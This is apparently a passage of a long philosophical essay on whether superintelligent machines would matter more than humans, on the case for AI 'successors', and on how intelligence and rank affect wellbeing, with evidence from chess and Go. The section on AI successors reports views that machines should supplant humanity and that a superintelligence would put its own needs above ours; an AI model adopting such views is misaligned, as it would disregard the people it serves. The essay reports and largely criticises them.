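Some humans do not meet the threshold either. Rawls includes infants because they have the potential to become moral persons. He says that people who permanently lack moral personality "may present a difficulty". He does not examine this difficulty, but he thinks it would be unwise to deny anyone justice for lacking moral personality.

McMahan considers people who are conscious but were born without the potential for mental capacities higher than those of the most developed animals. He says most people think it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life. Nobody proposes killing a human with the same capacities, even to save several other people. If mental capacity determines moral status, it is hard to see why the two cases differ. If something else determines it, we need to know what that is and why chimpanzees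 lack it.

*Challenges to Human Equality* (McMahan, 2008) explores a compromise with two thresholds of mental capacity. Below the lower one, a being's interests may be traded against those of others. Above the higher one, everyone has the same strong protection against being sacrificed. In between, protection increases gradually with capacity. This avoids a sudden jump in status as a child grows up, but still gives very young children and some disabled people less protection than other humans. McMahan also considers having no thresholds, so that protection always rises with capacity. He calls this elitist view "profoundly counterintuitive", but concludes that belief in human equality seems to rest on "distressingly insecure foundations".

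Many people object to even discussing whether moral status depends on mental capacity. Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008) reports on a conference at which Singer and McMahan defended mental capacity as a measure of moral status in "a largely hostile environment". McMahan accepts that such arguments could lead to worse treatment of disabled people. He says the philosophers who first compared disabled people with animals wanted people to treat animals better, and took it as given that disabled people are equal to others.

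McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. If people with the most severe cognitive disabilities have the same moral status as everyone else, then even a huge difference in mental capacity need not affect status. Anyone confident of this equality therefore has a good reason to deny that superintelligent machines would matter more than humans. But they must then either explain why humans rank above chimpanzees without appealing to mental capacity, or give up that ranking.

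McMahan is inclined to think that supra-persons might have a higher status. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person if that is the only way to save about a thousand others from being murdered. He finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons would be enough to justify killing one of us, whereas it might take 1,100 or even 2,000 of us to justify killing one of them. He thinks a single threshold, with all humans above it and all animals below, is "too congenial to be true". This is a good reason for suspicion, but a rule can suit the people who believe in it and still be right, as with the rule against murder, which benefits most of us.

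### Why creating a higher status might be wrong

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that a moral status higher than that of persons is probably possible, and that it would be wrong to create anyone who had it. His argument concerns "post-persons", humans whose minds have been greatly enhanced by biotechnology or computer implants, but it would apply equally to machines with the same abilities.

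Agar compares moral status to the levels at a language school. Small differences in how well students speak Spanish don't affect which class they join, but large ones do. Similarly, all humans could have the same moral status even if a being that reasoned far better than us had a higher one.

Buchanan argued that the idea of a higher level of moral status is unconvincing unless someone can say what it would take to reach it. Agar replies that we should not expect to be able to say this. He thinks that anyone who properly understands a kind of reasoning can do it, at least haltingly, so anyone who could describe the requirement would already meet it. He relies instead on the pattern that rocks have no status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Since there is probably no limit to how far practical reasoning can improve, he thinks there is likely to be a fourth level above us.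 He would accept the word of sincere beings who reasoned better than he does, just as he accepts from mathematicians that 0.999... equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

The pattern is weak evidence for a level above persons, because it has only three cases and the steps between them are of different kinds. Sheep differ from rocks in being able to feel, and people differ from sheep in being able to answer for what they do. Neither step is an increase in something the level below already had, so they give little reason to expect that better reasoning alone would produce another level. McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about this, but suggests that supra-persons might have new abilities, such as directly experiencing other people's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view.

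Deferring to superior minds is also riskier on questions of moral status than in mathematics. Mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999... equals 1, but post-persons would be judging whether they themselves should come first. They could be sincere and still be biased in their own favour, as many of the Europeans who ranked peoples by intellect presumably were.

Agar's case against creating post-persons assumes that post-persons would treat everyone as they deserve. Most people think it is wrong to sacrifice a person in a medical experiment, however great the benefits to others, but they allow painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for humans. Agar suggests that persons have this protection because they have the highest moral status of anyone involved. Post-persons would have a higher status, and could then be entitled to experiment on humans. Humans would get little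 in return, just as monkeys don't receive the Parkinson's treatment they helped to develop. Since the post-persons would be acting rightly, the victims could complain only about whoever created the post-persons, because nobody has a duty to create beings whose needs outrank everyone else's.

Agar's argument depends heavily on his explanation of why people may not be sacrificed. If the reason is that people can reason and answer for their actions, they would still be protected after post-persons arrived. Agar prefers his own explanation because it matches how humans treat monkeys, but that match could just as well be evidence that humans treat monkeys badly.

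Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that there could be post-persons, beings who matter more than we do, but disputes that creating them would be wrong. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) objects that Agar's argument favors ordinary persons. It argues that Agar shows at most that creating post-persons would be bad for us, and that if they matter more than we do, their good lives should presumably count for a great deal. Agar could answer that a being that never exists does not miss out on a good life, whereas the people who would suffer from its arrival already exist.

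### Taking humanity's side

Bernard Williams thinks the argument goes wrong by asking who matters more from no one's point of view in particular, because he believes there is no such point of view. Humans are more important *to us*, which is hardly surprising. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are. This answer covers people with severe cognitive disabilities more easily than a threshold of mental capacity does.

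Singer calls this kind of preference speciesism, by analogy with racism. Bernard Williams replies that racists and sexists seldom rely on race or sex alone, and make false claims about other people's intellect or morals when they have to justify themselves. People who care specially about humans don't need any such claim. He adds that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, because they cannot ask for justifications. He thinks a white man who saw this as the only question about his relations with people of color would already be prejudiced.

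The point about animals doesn't help with machines, because they can already argue back. Bernard Williams saw that the same would be true of intelligent aliens, and said that anyone who asked only how we should treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem".

Bernard Williams then imagines benevolent aliens who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much loyalty to one's own species causes instability, so they plan to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate on principle, and others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams next supposes that the aliens decide this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Collaborators who hesitate cannot be sure that their reluctance isn't another selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question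 left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

The story shows what could happen if people agreed to give up every attachment they couldn't justify to an impartial judge, but it doesn't show that the aliens would be mistaken. A mother can stand by her son at his trial and still know that he is guilty. Loyalty also has limits. It may justify saving a human before a machine, but it would hardly justify torturing the machine for fun. Bernard Williams himself says that movements based on group loyalty often involve lies and violence.

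In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Bernard Williams's conclusions against Singer and Julian Savulescu. Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Machines raise a further problem because they could be loyal to their own kind. Loyalty to other humans would give people a reason to resist machines that threatened them, but it wouldn't give the machines a reason to stop threatening humans.

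Some people combine loyalty to their own species with a threshold of moral agency. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a blog post defending experiments on animals, considers superior aliens who might experiment on humans. It argues that if the aliens were moral, they would recognize all moral agents as equals and leave us alone. If they were malevolent, the only question would be which side we were on. The two answers are consistent, but both conveniently favor humans, and neither protects laboratory animals.

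### The case for AI successors

Other people accept that greater minds might matter more and are happy for them to take over. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as humanity's "mind children" and expected them to supplant humans eventually. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that succession by AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it rather than resist. The astronomer Avi Loeb suggests in *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American, that building our successors might be humanity's greatest achievement. The podcast host Daniel Faggella asks his guests what kind of AI would be a "worthy successor" to humanity.

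Something can be inevitable without being good, like death. Greater intelligence isn't enough to make an outcome good either. If machines proved every theorem and filled the galaxy but felt nothing, nobody would be there to enjoy any of it.

Loeb adds that AI systems could last longer than stars. But he also says that microbes and crocodiles may be better than humans at long-term survival, and he does not suggest leaving the future to them. He also hopes that AI could carry on the "flame of consciousness" and promote "our goals" in the universe. These hopes make his proposal much more attractive but less of a replacement, since beings with human consciousness and human goals would continue much of what humans care about.

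According to Aaronson in *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Faggella thinks a future AI's values would probably be as incomprehensible to us as ours are to a sea snail, and that we need to make peace with this. Aaronson answered that some moral rules may be universal. Any thriving civilization might accept the Golden Rule, just as it would accept that 5 is prime. If he is wrong and our descendants' morality turns out to be completely alien, he finds it hard to have any preferences about their future. Faggella commented that he hoped Aaronson was right, but that the Golden Rule was probably mostly "a mammalian thing".

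If Faggella is right about the sea snail, it is hard to see how anyone could pick out a worthy successor, since a sea snail can't tell a kind person from a murderer. We could judge a machine worthy only by values we at least partly understand.

People who call AI our offspring may also expect it to look after us. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists moral principles that a conscious superintelligence might hold and gives a confidence level for each. Van Belle has low confidence that such a being would favor its creators as family, and low confidence that greater consciousness would make it more moral. He has high confidence that the being would put its own needs above ours. Van Belle says these ratings are subjective and have no empirical support. He is right not to assume that intelligence, consciousness and morality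 increase together, because the case for successors needs all three.

Even if we could build machines with all three, and they would live wonderful lives, it would not follow that they should replace us. If human lives contain 100 units of value and the machines' lives would contain 1,000, then having both gives 1,100. Replacing us would produce more value only if we competed with the machines for resources, for example if the land and energy that support humans could support extra machines whose lives were worth 300. A theory that only adds up value would then favor replacing us. Most people would reject that reasoning in ordinary life, for example if a happy family of six wanted to evict a lonely widower from his house because they would enjoy it more.

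A slower succession, in which people freely chose to have fewer children and left the future to machines, would avoid this objection. People who care about humanity for its own sake would still regret it, but nobody would have been wronged. Machines with good values would presumably want to take over only this way, so worthier successors would give anyone less reason to push humans aside.

### Evidence that could change minds

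Evidence about whether AI systems are conscious would matter most to Singer and to people who welcome AI successors. If the systems feel nothing, they have no pleasures or pains for Singer to count, and they cannot be the successors Loeb welcomes. If they do feel, people may already be wronging them, even if they are no more intelligent than a mouse.

Such evidence is hard to get. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Aaronson's post, asked, "How do you measure consciousness?" People usually recognize it from one another's behavior. But language models are trained on text that conscious people wrote, so they could describe feelings convincingly whether or not they had any. Philosophers have proposed training a system only on text that doesn't mention inner experience. If it still began to puzzle over its own experience, that would be much better evidence than a chatbot's claim to be conscious. If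 it didn't, we would have learned little, since dogs have experiences without puzzling over them.

On Buchanan's view, it would matter more whether machines developed a new ability that plausibly affected moral status. Truly sharing other beings' experiences, as McMahan imagines, might be such an ability. If machines became vastly better at reasoning over decades and no such ability appeared, Agar's fourth level would look less likely. Agar would also have to change his mind if superior minds sincerely told us that we were their equals. At present, such a statement from a machine would prove little, because companies train their models in what to say about themselves.

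Laboratory results would have less effect on people who side with humanity out of loyalty, since they do not claim that humans are better than machines. Living with machines might affect them more. Someone who grew up with a machine that remembered her childhood and comforted her when her parents died might come to think of it as one of us.

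## How much intelligence and rank contribute to wellbeing

Even if machines never mattered more than people, people might still be worse off if they were no longer the most intelligent beings. Whether they would be depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call wellbeing. Psychologists have also studied whether more intelligent people are happier, which provides some evidence.

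### What would count as a loss

Philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into three kinds. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. According to desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. According to objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

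To apply these theories to rank alone, suppose engineers build a machine that reasons better than any human, confirm this with tests, and then seal it in a vault. The machine takes nobody's job and has no power over anyone, so humans have lost only their rank as the most intelligent beings.

For a hedonist, the machine harms people only if it makes them feel worse. If the engineers keep it secret, nobody is worse off. If they announce it, some people will be upset, and their distress counts even if it is silly. Others may be delighted. The hedonist therefore needs to know how many people feel better or worse, by how much, and for how long.

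Under a desire theory, even the secret machine could harm someone who wants humans to be the most intelligent beings, because that desire is no longer satisfied, whether or not they find out. But many desire theorists limit which desires count. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness, wanting him to recover, and then forgetting about him. If the stranger recovers years later, Parfit's desire is satisfied, but it is hard to believe that Parfit's own life has gone any better. A wish for humans to remain the most intelligent beings seems similar. Lee Sedol's wish to be the best Go player was about his own life, so he has a much better claim to have lost something.

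Desires can also change. Children who grow up after the machine is built may never want humans to be the most intelligent beings, just as people today don't want humans to be the fastest animals.

Under an objective list theory, whether losing the top rank in intelligence makes people worse off depends on what is on the list. Rank would be an odd thing to include, since people could then improve their lives by making everyone else less intelligent. Most lists include achievement, and people could lose some of that if ranking first were part of what makes an achievement valuable. Karlan's cases about Go players suggest that it is at most a small part. The machine in the vault doesn't take away anyone's knowledge either, and people who hear about it gain a true belief about their rank.

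### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill was a hedonist, but he argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that intellect matters to wellbeing, even if a contented dog has more pleasure than a troubled philosopher. "It is better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied," he wrote. He thought pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. He believed such people strongly prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, and that few would agree to become an animal even if they could have all of the animal's pleasures.

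Mill's argument is probably the best case that intellect is central to human wellbeing. If he is right, people who left all their thinking to machines would lose some of their best pleasures, even if they felt perfectly content. He compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that is easily killed, and thought that in most people this capacity dies if their work and company give them no chance to use it.

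But Mill's test compares pleasures rather than the people who have them. A woman who loves working out a proof gets the same pleasure from it whether or not a machine could have done it faster. Mill values the exercise of intellect, and people can exercise theirs even if they aren't the most intelligent beings.

Mill says we may attribute people's refusal to become animals to pride, among other things, but that the best name for it is a sense of dignity. He is describing their unwillingness to sink to a lower kind of life, and a person's life does not become a lower kind when a machine surpasses them. Someone who cares about rank might still point to the passage, because this dignity could sound like the dignity of a superior.

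Mill says that if the pig or the fool disagrees with him, it is because they know only their own side of the question. By this reasoning, if conscious machines had pleasures far beyond ours, we would be in the fool's position, and our contentment would not show that we were missing nothing. But we already lack those pleasures, so building the machines would not take them from us.

### Whether more intelligent people are happier

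Clever people are about as happy as everyone else. Veenhoven and Choi (2012), in *Does Intelligence Boost Happiness?*, reviewed 23 studies of 15,827 people in ten countries and found no correlation between IQ and how much people enjoyed their lives. In four of the six studies that followed ordinary people over time, those with higher scores at the start were no happier later. Among exceptionally gifted schoolchildren, those with IQs above 180 were no happier 40 years later than those with IQs above 140. This fits Mill's concession that a being with higher faculties needs more to make it happy and probably suffers more acutely.

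Veenhoven and Choi found the results too varied to combine statistically. Gonzalez-Mulé, Carter and Mount (2017) did pool earlier results in *Are smarter people happier?*, and found a correlation of 0.11 between mental ability and life satisfaction, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This accounts for about 1% of the differences in satisfaction between people. Jarrett (2017) reports in *Smarter people are happier, says new analysis involving 80,000 participants* that this result came from 33 papers covering nearly 50,000 people and was not statistically significant. In newer data, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) found a correlation of −0.001 with life satisfaction among 674 people, and −0.04 with momentary happiness among 3,688, in *Is IQ related to happiness and life satisfaction?*.

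Intelligence seems to matter more for happiness at the bottom of the range. *The relationship between happiness and intelligent quotient* (Ali, Ambler and colleagues, 2012) used a survey of 6,870 adults in England and estimated their verbal IQ from how well they read 50 words aloud. Compared with people who scored 120 to 129, those who scored 70 to 79 had 1.43 times the odds of giving a less happy answer. But people who scored 100 to 109 were about as happy as the top group.

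Much of the difference seems to come from problems that tend to accompany a low score. When Ali and colleagues adjusted for income, the gap in happiness between the lowest and highest IQ groups was no longer statistically significant. Needing help with everyday tasks such as shopping and paperwork explained slightly more of the link between IQ and happiness than income did. When they adjusted for these and several other factors together, the lowest group came out happier than the highest. That adjustment removes much of the harm that low intelligence may do, so the result does not mean that low intelligence makes people happy. It does suggest that low intelligence reduces happiness mainly by making people poorer, less healthy and less independent.

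Dolan (2026), in *Is intelligence related to happiness?*, describes a 2025 study of more than 270,000 Norwegian men. Those who scored higher on intelligence tests at conscription had a lower risk of almost every mental disorder studied, up to their late thirties. Results for the very intelligent conflict. In one study, members of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on intelligence tests, reported lower wellbeing than average people, while gifted adults in a German study were about as satisfied as anyone else. The German result is probably the better guide, because people who choose to join Mensa may not be typical of high scorers.

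Other things predict happiness much better. Ali and colleagues' survey asked people whether they were very happy, fairly happy or not too happy, and their figures for different groups give a sense of scale:

| Group | Share who were "not too happy" |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 7.4% |
| Single or divorced | 10.3% |
| Low income | 11.4% |
| IQ of 70 to 79 | 11.5% |
| Fewer than four close friends or relatives | 20.2% |
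| Poor health | 39.7% |

The people with the lowest IQs, those with few close ties and those in poor health each make up roughly 6% to 8% of the sample, so the comparison is fairly even. The table probably exaggerates the effects of friendship and health, because unhappiness may lead people to lose friends or rate their health as worse, but is less likely to make them worse at reading words aloud.

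In American data, marriage is also more strongly associated with happiness than vocabulary is. In *Relative Verbal Intelligence and Happiness*, Nikolaev and McGee (2016) analyzed data from about 25,000 people who reported how happy they were and took a ten-word vocabulary test. They estimated that getting every word right rather than none was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of a happier answer, while being married rather than never married was associated with about 2.2 times the odds.

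Comparing countries gives a different result from comparing individuals. Across 143 nations, Veenhoven and Choi found a correlation of about 0.60 between average IQ and average happiness. They concluded that "smartness of all" contributes more to happiness than being smarter than others, perhaps because intelligent populations build better institutions. If so, people might gain from machines that made their society more intelligent, even though the machines outranked them in intelligence.

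But that conclusion is shaky. The correlation fell to 0.35 after Veenhoven and Choi adjusted for purchasing power, and it was only 0.17 among rich nations. The correlation also depends heavily on low IQ estimates for African countries, which psychologists such as Jelte Wicherts have criticized for relying on unrepresentative samples. Richer countries may simply have both better schools and happier people.

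The English survey suggests a different way that more intelligent machines could affect happiness. People with low scores have to live in a world designed for people with abilities they lack. If machines came to run banks and tax offices in ways no human could follow, everyone might need the kind of help with paperwork that the least happy people in the survey often needed, though machines could also fill in the forms.

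### Rank among people

None of this shows that people don't care how they compare with others. The best evidence that they do concerns money. Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), in *Money and Happiness*, analyzed 86,679 answers that British adults gave to a household survey between 1997 and 2004. They gave each person an income rank between 0 and 1:

Rank = (number of people in the group who earn less) ÷ (number of other people in the group)

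Someone who earns more than 80 of the 100 other people in a group has an income rank of 0.8. After Boyce and colleagues accounted for differences such as age and marital status, people at the top were 0.29 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives than those at the bottom. Once they knew someone's rank, also knowing their actual income did not help predict their satisfaction. If rank is what matters, a raise makes people more satisfied only if it moves them past somebody else, who then drops a place.

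People also seem to compare themselves more with those above them than with those below. The predictions were most accurate when Boyce and colleagues gave each person with a higher income 1.75 times as much weight as each person with a lower income.

This supports the view that rank matters, but the effect is fairly modest. The very top and the very bottom differ by 0.29 standard deviations, and few people ever move from one to the other. When Boyce and colleagues followed the same people from year to year, the estimated effect of rank fell from about 0.30 to 0.06. Contented people may earn more in the first place. Income also buys things and brings respect, and Boyce and colleagues think income rank may partly stand in for social rank in general.

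Nikolaev and McGee looked for the same effect in intelligence. They compared each person's vocabulary score with the average for people of the same sex and age group in the same state. This relative score predicted happiness, and once they controlled for it, the person's own score no longer did. They estimate that more than 40% of the most verbally intelligent people in a group would call themselves very happy, compared with 24% of the least verbally intelligent.

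These percentages are misleading. They come from holding a person's score fixed and changing only the group's average. The average person got six words right. For someone with that score to go from six words below the group's average to six words above it, the average would have to fall from 12 to 0, on a test with only ten words. A more realistic comparison is between two people in the same group, one of whom knows one more word than the other. By the same estimates, the one who knows more has about 4% higher odds of giving a happier answer. Rank in intelligence may well affect happiness, but this study gives little reason to think the effect is large.

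People's beliefs about their intelligence may matter more than their actual intelligence. Veenhoven and Choi mention several studies that found strong correlations between happiness and how intelligent people think they are. This may be just because happy people think well of themselves. But if the belief contributes to happiness, a machine that makes people feel stupid could make them less happy without changing how intelligent they are.

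Schools offer a close parallel because pupils compare themselves by how well they think. In a 2003 study of more than 100,000 15-year-olds in 26 countries, the psychologists Herbert Marsh and Kit-Tai Hau found that, among pupils who did equally well on tests, those at schools with higher average scores had a lower opinion of their own academic ability. Marsh calls this the big-fish-little-pond effect. Because these pupils were equally capable but differed in rank, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of rank.

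However, the effect is on pupils' opinion of their own ability, not on their satisfaction with life as a whole. The psychologist Suniya Luthar found high rates of anxiety and depression at high-achieving American schools, but she attributed much of this to constant pressure to succeed. Classmates add to that pressure because they want the same university places. Pupils might find an intelligent machine easier to live with than a brilliant classmate, because it would not compete with them for those places.

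### Whether people compare themselves with machines

The effect of rank among people on wellbeing is relevant to AI only if people also compare themselves with machines. If they don't, AI leaves everyone's rank among other humans unchanged.

If people include machines in the comparison, their rank depends heavily on how they count them. Suppose a woman believes she is more intelligent than 80 of the 100 other people she compares herself with, which gives her a rank of 0.8. If she adds one machine that she ranks above herself, her rank falls to 80 ÷ 101, or about 0.79. If she instead counts a thousand copies of that machine as separate rivals, her rank falls to 80 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.07. Most people would presumably count the copies as one rival, but nobody seems to have tested this.

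Experiments show that people sometimes compare themselves with AI. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, ran 11 experiments with 6,801 people. In one, everyone read the same Robert Frost poem, but some were told that an AI had written it and the rest that another survey participant had. The first group was more confident that they could write a better poem (3.74 versus 2.91 on a seven-point scale). In another, 23.5% of people who read a story they thought an AI had written offered to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had written it.

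Reich and Teeny suggest that people consider AI worse than humans at creative work, so comparing themselves with it makes them more confident. The confidence was not justified, since independent raters found the more confident group's cartoon captions no funnier. The boost was weaker for summarizing facts, because people think AI is at least as good as they are at that. The effect in these experiments depends on whether people *think* AI is ahead. The experiments were run in 2024 and early 2025, and as people's opinion of AI rises, the comparison could begin to hurt.

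In *Who's Better?* (Yaar and Erel, 2025), participants searched for symbols printed on cubes while a robot did a similar task beside them. People whose robot did better than they did ended up with lower self-esteem and less belief in their own abilities than people whose robot did equally well or worse. They also became less accurate. The robot didn't threaten their jobs, so this is close to a pure loss of rank, and it is evidence that such a loss can hurt. The study doesn't show that the feeling lasts. Someone who worked next to the robot for a year might get used to it and stop noticing its score.

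Losing to a machine can also motivate people. In the two studies in *Human vs. machine*, people who believed that an artificial agent had beaten them at a mental task did better afterward, as long as they did not feel threatened by it or uncomfortable with it. *It's better than me*, a survey of 121 adults, found no link between chatbot use and self-esteem about performance, but a small survey of whoever was available is weak evidence either way. *Emotionless competition at work*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes people who lost to an AI at poker and then trusted it less and thought it less competent. The institute explains this by envy and self-doubt, which suggests that people saw the AI as a rival.

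Some of the unease about AI may concern rank among humans. *More to lose* reports five studies in which people who ranked above their peers were more opposed to powerful AI aids in the area where they excelled. They may have worried that the aid would help everyone else catch up. *The Comparative Trap* (2026) describes people who treat what they can do with AI as part of their own ability, and compare it with what others can do with AI. For these people, AI is more a tool than an opponent, and they still compete with one another even if a machine surpasses them all.

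Self-esteem is also only part of wellbeing. On a hedonist view, a man who feels a little slower than the robot beside him is worse off if the feeling is unpleasant, but loneliness may harm him much more. The experiments give no reason to think that being outranked by a machine matters nearly as much as having friends or good health.

### Whether doing tasks better makes a machine superhuman

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the comparison between humans and AI misleads people. At a conference in September 2023, she asked the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy or moral intelligence could become "superhuman" merely by solving problems faster. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, her essay on the exchange, Vallor (2024) argues that performing a task with superhuman speed or accuracy is very different from *being* more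 than human. She describes an AI tool as "dark inside", meaning that it feels no pain, joy or love and has no sense of its place in the world.

If she is right, the machine has no pleasures or desires and can hardly have friends, so it has no more wellbeing than we do under any of the three theories. People who envy it for proving theorems would be envying something that doesn't benefit from proving them.

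People who call an AI "superhuman" do not always mean as much as Vallor fears. When they say it of a chess program, they usually mean only that it beats every human at chess. Bengio was warning about losing control, and a machine with no inner experience could still take control. Vallor more or less accepts this when she agrees that powerful, unreliable systems are dangerous. She also treats it as settled that AI has no feelings, which is easier to believe of a program that waits for questions than of the agents that now work toward goals for hours.

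Her main worry is that this way of talking makes people value human agency less, and some evidence supports it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, ran three experiments with 920 people. Those who saw robots as having more agency, meaning the ability to think and act for themselves, considered agency less important to being human. Aaronson predicted this kind of redefinition in his poem. It could protect people's pride, but it wouldn't be worth it if they also cared less about making their own decisions.

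### Lessons from dementia care

Some people describe advanced dementia, in which a person loses much of their intellect, as a "living death". Paula Boddington, a philosopher who has worked on both AI ethics and dementia care, suggests in *Artificial intelligence, the limits of human cognition, and the poverty of 'rationality'* (2025) that AI could put the rest of us in a similar position to people with dementia, at the bottom of a "gradient of reason".

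Boddington objects to the idea of intelligence behind this ranking. Russell defines humans as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. She thinks this definition fits neatly with a philosophical account of persons as rational agents who form plans and carry them out. On that account, being a person is a kind of success that some people fail to achieve.

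Her evidence against it comes largely from Pia Kontos, a researcher who spent long periods observing people with advanced dementia in care homes. One woman stopped at a mirror to adjust her lipstick and said she looked dead without a little color. When carers put a bib on another woman before each meal, she carefully pulled out her pearl necklace, a wedding present, so that the others could see it. A third woman had not spoken for a long time, but when the resident next to her became upset, she put a hand on the resident's arm and sang her a lullaby.

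Boddington acknowledges the objection that such behavior might just be habit that remains after thought is lost. Habit might explain the lipstick, but it explains the lullaby less convincingly, because the woman sang it to someone who needed comforting.

The argument is consistent with intellect adding something to a life. Dementia is a terrible loss that most people would give up a great deal to avoid. But dementia reduces a person's mental capacity, while the machine in the vault lowers only their rank. If someone who can no longer hold a conversation is still a person, then someone who can think as well as ever is no less a person because a machine thinks better.

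Assumptions about a person's intelligence can affect how others treat them. Boddington describes hospital wards where staff mistook a patient's wish to get up and stretch their legs for aimless "wandering" because they already assumed the patient was not thinking. If people came to regard ordinary human reasoning as a poor version of a machine's, they might start to dismiss one another's reasons in the same way.

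## What happened in chess, Go and mathematics once machines were better

When machines reason better than people, people might think less of their own reasoning, or they might carry on much as before. Chess players have lived with stronger machines for more than twenty years and Go players for about ten, while mathematicians are just starting to. If being surpassed took most of the value out of an activity, people should have started quitting chess and Go, or caring less about playing them well.

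### Chess since Deep Blue

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a six-game match to IBM's Deep Blue. Twenty years later the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in nine hours. *Science After Super Intelligence* (Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer, Nautilus, 2026) says that no human will ever match the level it reached, and reports that more people play chess now than ever before. Chess.com has passed 150 million members, and more people also enter tournaments in person.

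A membership count includes people who signed up and soon stopped playing, so the number of regular players must be much smaller. Chess also grew for reasons unrelated to machines' superiority, such as the lockdowns of 2020 and *The Queen's Gambit*, a popular television drama of the same year. The figures rule out a collapse, but they don't show whether the game would have grown even faster if humans had still been the best at it.

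Grandmasters now train with programs that play better than they do. Kempes and Krakauer describe these engines as coaches that improve a player's game, while the player still chooses the moves in a tournament. In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao mention that players also use engines to revisit old opening theories, look for weaknesses in programs they could never beat in a normal game, and hold contests that allow varying amounts of AI assistance.

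Engines have also changed what spectators see. Many broadcasts show a bar with the engine's estimate of who is ahead. In *go lives*, Lantz says the bar helps him follow the game as a casual observer. With the bar, a viewer may know that a grandmaster has blundered before the grandmaster does. People still prefer watching grandmasters to watching two engines play much better chess, even though viewers can see the grandmasters' mistakes so quickly.

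Klowden and Tao recall that people largely abandoned chess as a test of intelligence once engines could beat masters by searching mechanically through possible moves. Someone who played chess to show that humans had an ability machines lacked had good reason to stop in 1997, but most players evidently played for other reasons.

### Better moves in Go

After Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo in 2016, some professionals still gave Ke Jie, a 19-year-old who had already won four world titles, a chance against an improved version the following year. He lost all three games and wept after the last, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). Strong programs then became freely available, and professionals began to study with them every day.

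The largest study of what happened next is *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, by Minkyu Shin and colleagues. They took more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021 and used a superhuman program to judge each one. Roughly, they compared two estimates:

Cost of a move = (chance of winning after the program's preferred move) − (chance of winning after the player's move)

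Once superhuman AI existed, professionals gave up significantly less of their chance of winning when they moved. For example, a player gives up three percentage points by choosing a move that leaves a 53% chance of winning when the best move would have left 56%. Professionals also more often made moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

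*Computers and chess masters* describes two studies that help show whether AI caused Go players to improve, which a comparison of earlier and later years can't establish. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and leveled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Shin and colleagues found that players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, whereas players with access did. Soldiers may also have had less time to practice, but the timing of the improvement and the difference between the two groups together make a good case that AI helped.

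TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a blogger and competitive Go player who practices with AI, disagrees in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, and thinks the data in the large study suggest that AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. Whether the gain is small depends partly on what it is compared with. Two percentage points may look small beside the gap that still separates professionals from programs, but each player makes about a hundred decisions in a long game.

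### Copying and variety

It is also unclear whether professional Go players understand the game better or have just memorized the AI's answers. *PGD* (2022), which introduces a large collection of professional games, found that players' moves matched the AI's preferred moves much more often after 2016, especially in the first 50 moves. Their errors fell rapidly over the same period. A move that is new to tournament play doesn't prove understanding, because the player may have copied it from an AI.

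Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, asked how varied human openings have been since 1600, using 118,348 games between humans. One of his measures is Shannon diversity, which is higher when players spread their choices over more options:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of games with opening i. H is 2 if players divide their games equally among four openings, and falls to 1 if they divide them equally between two.

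Beheim found that openings have become less varied in recent years, but that AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in which ones people play. Variety fell as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones, so the internet may have contributed as much as AI did. His analysis concentrates on the first moves, so it would miss changes later in the game.

Go players also deferred to authority long before they had computers to copy. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticized a particular eighth move that was growing in popularity and had a respectable record. Professionals stopped playing it soon afterward. A player who gives up a move because KataGo, a leading free program, rates it poorly is similarly deferring to authority, though KataGo is more reliable.

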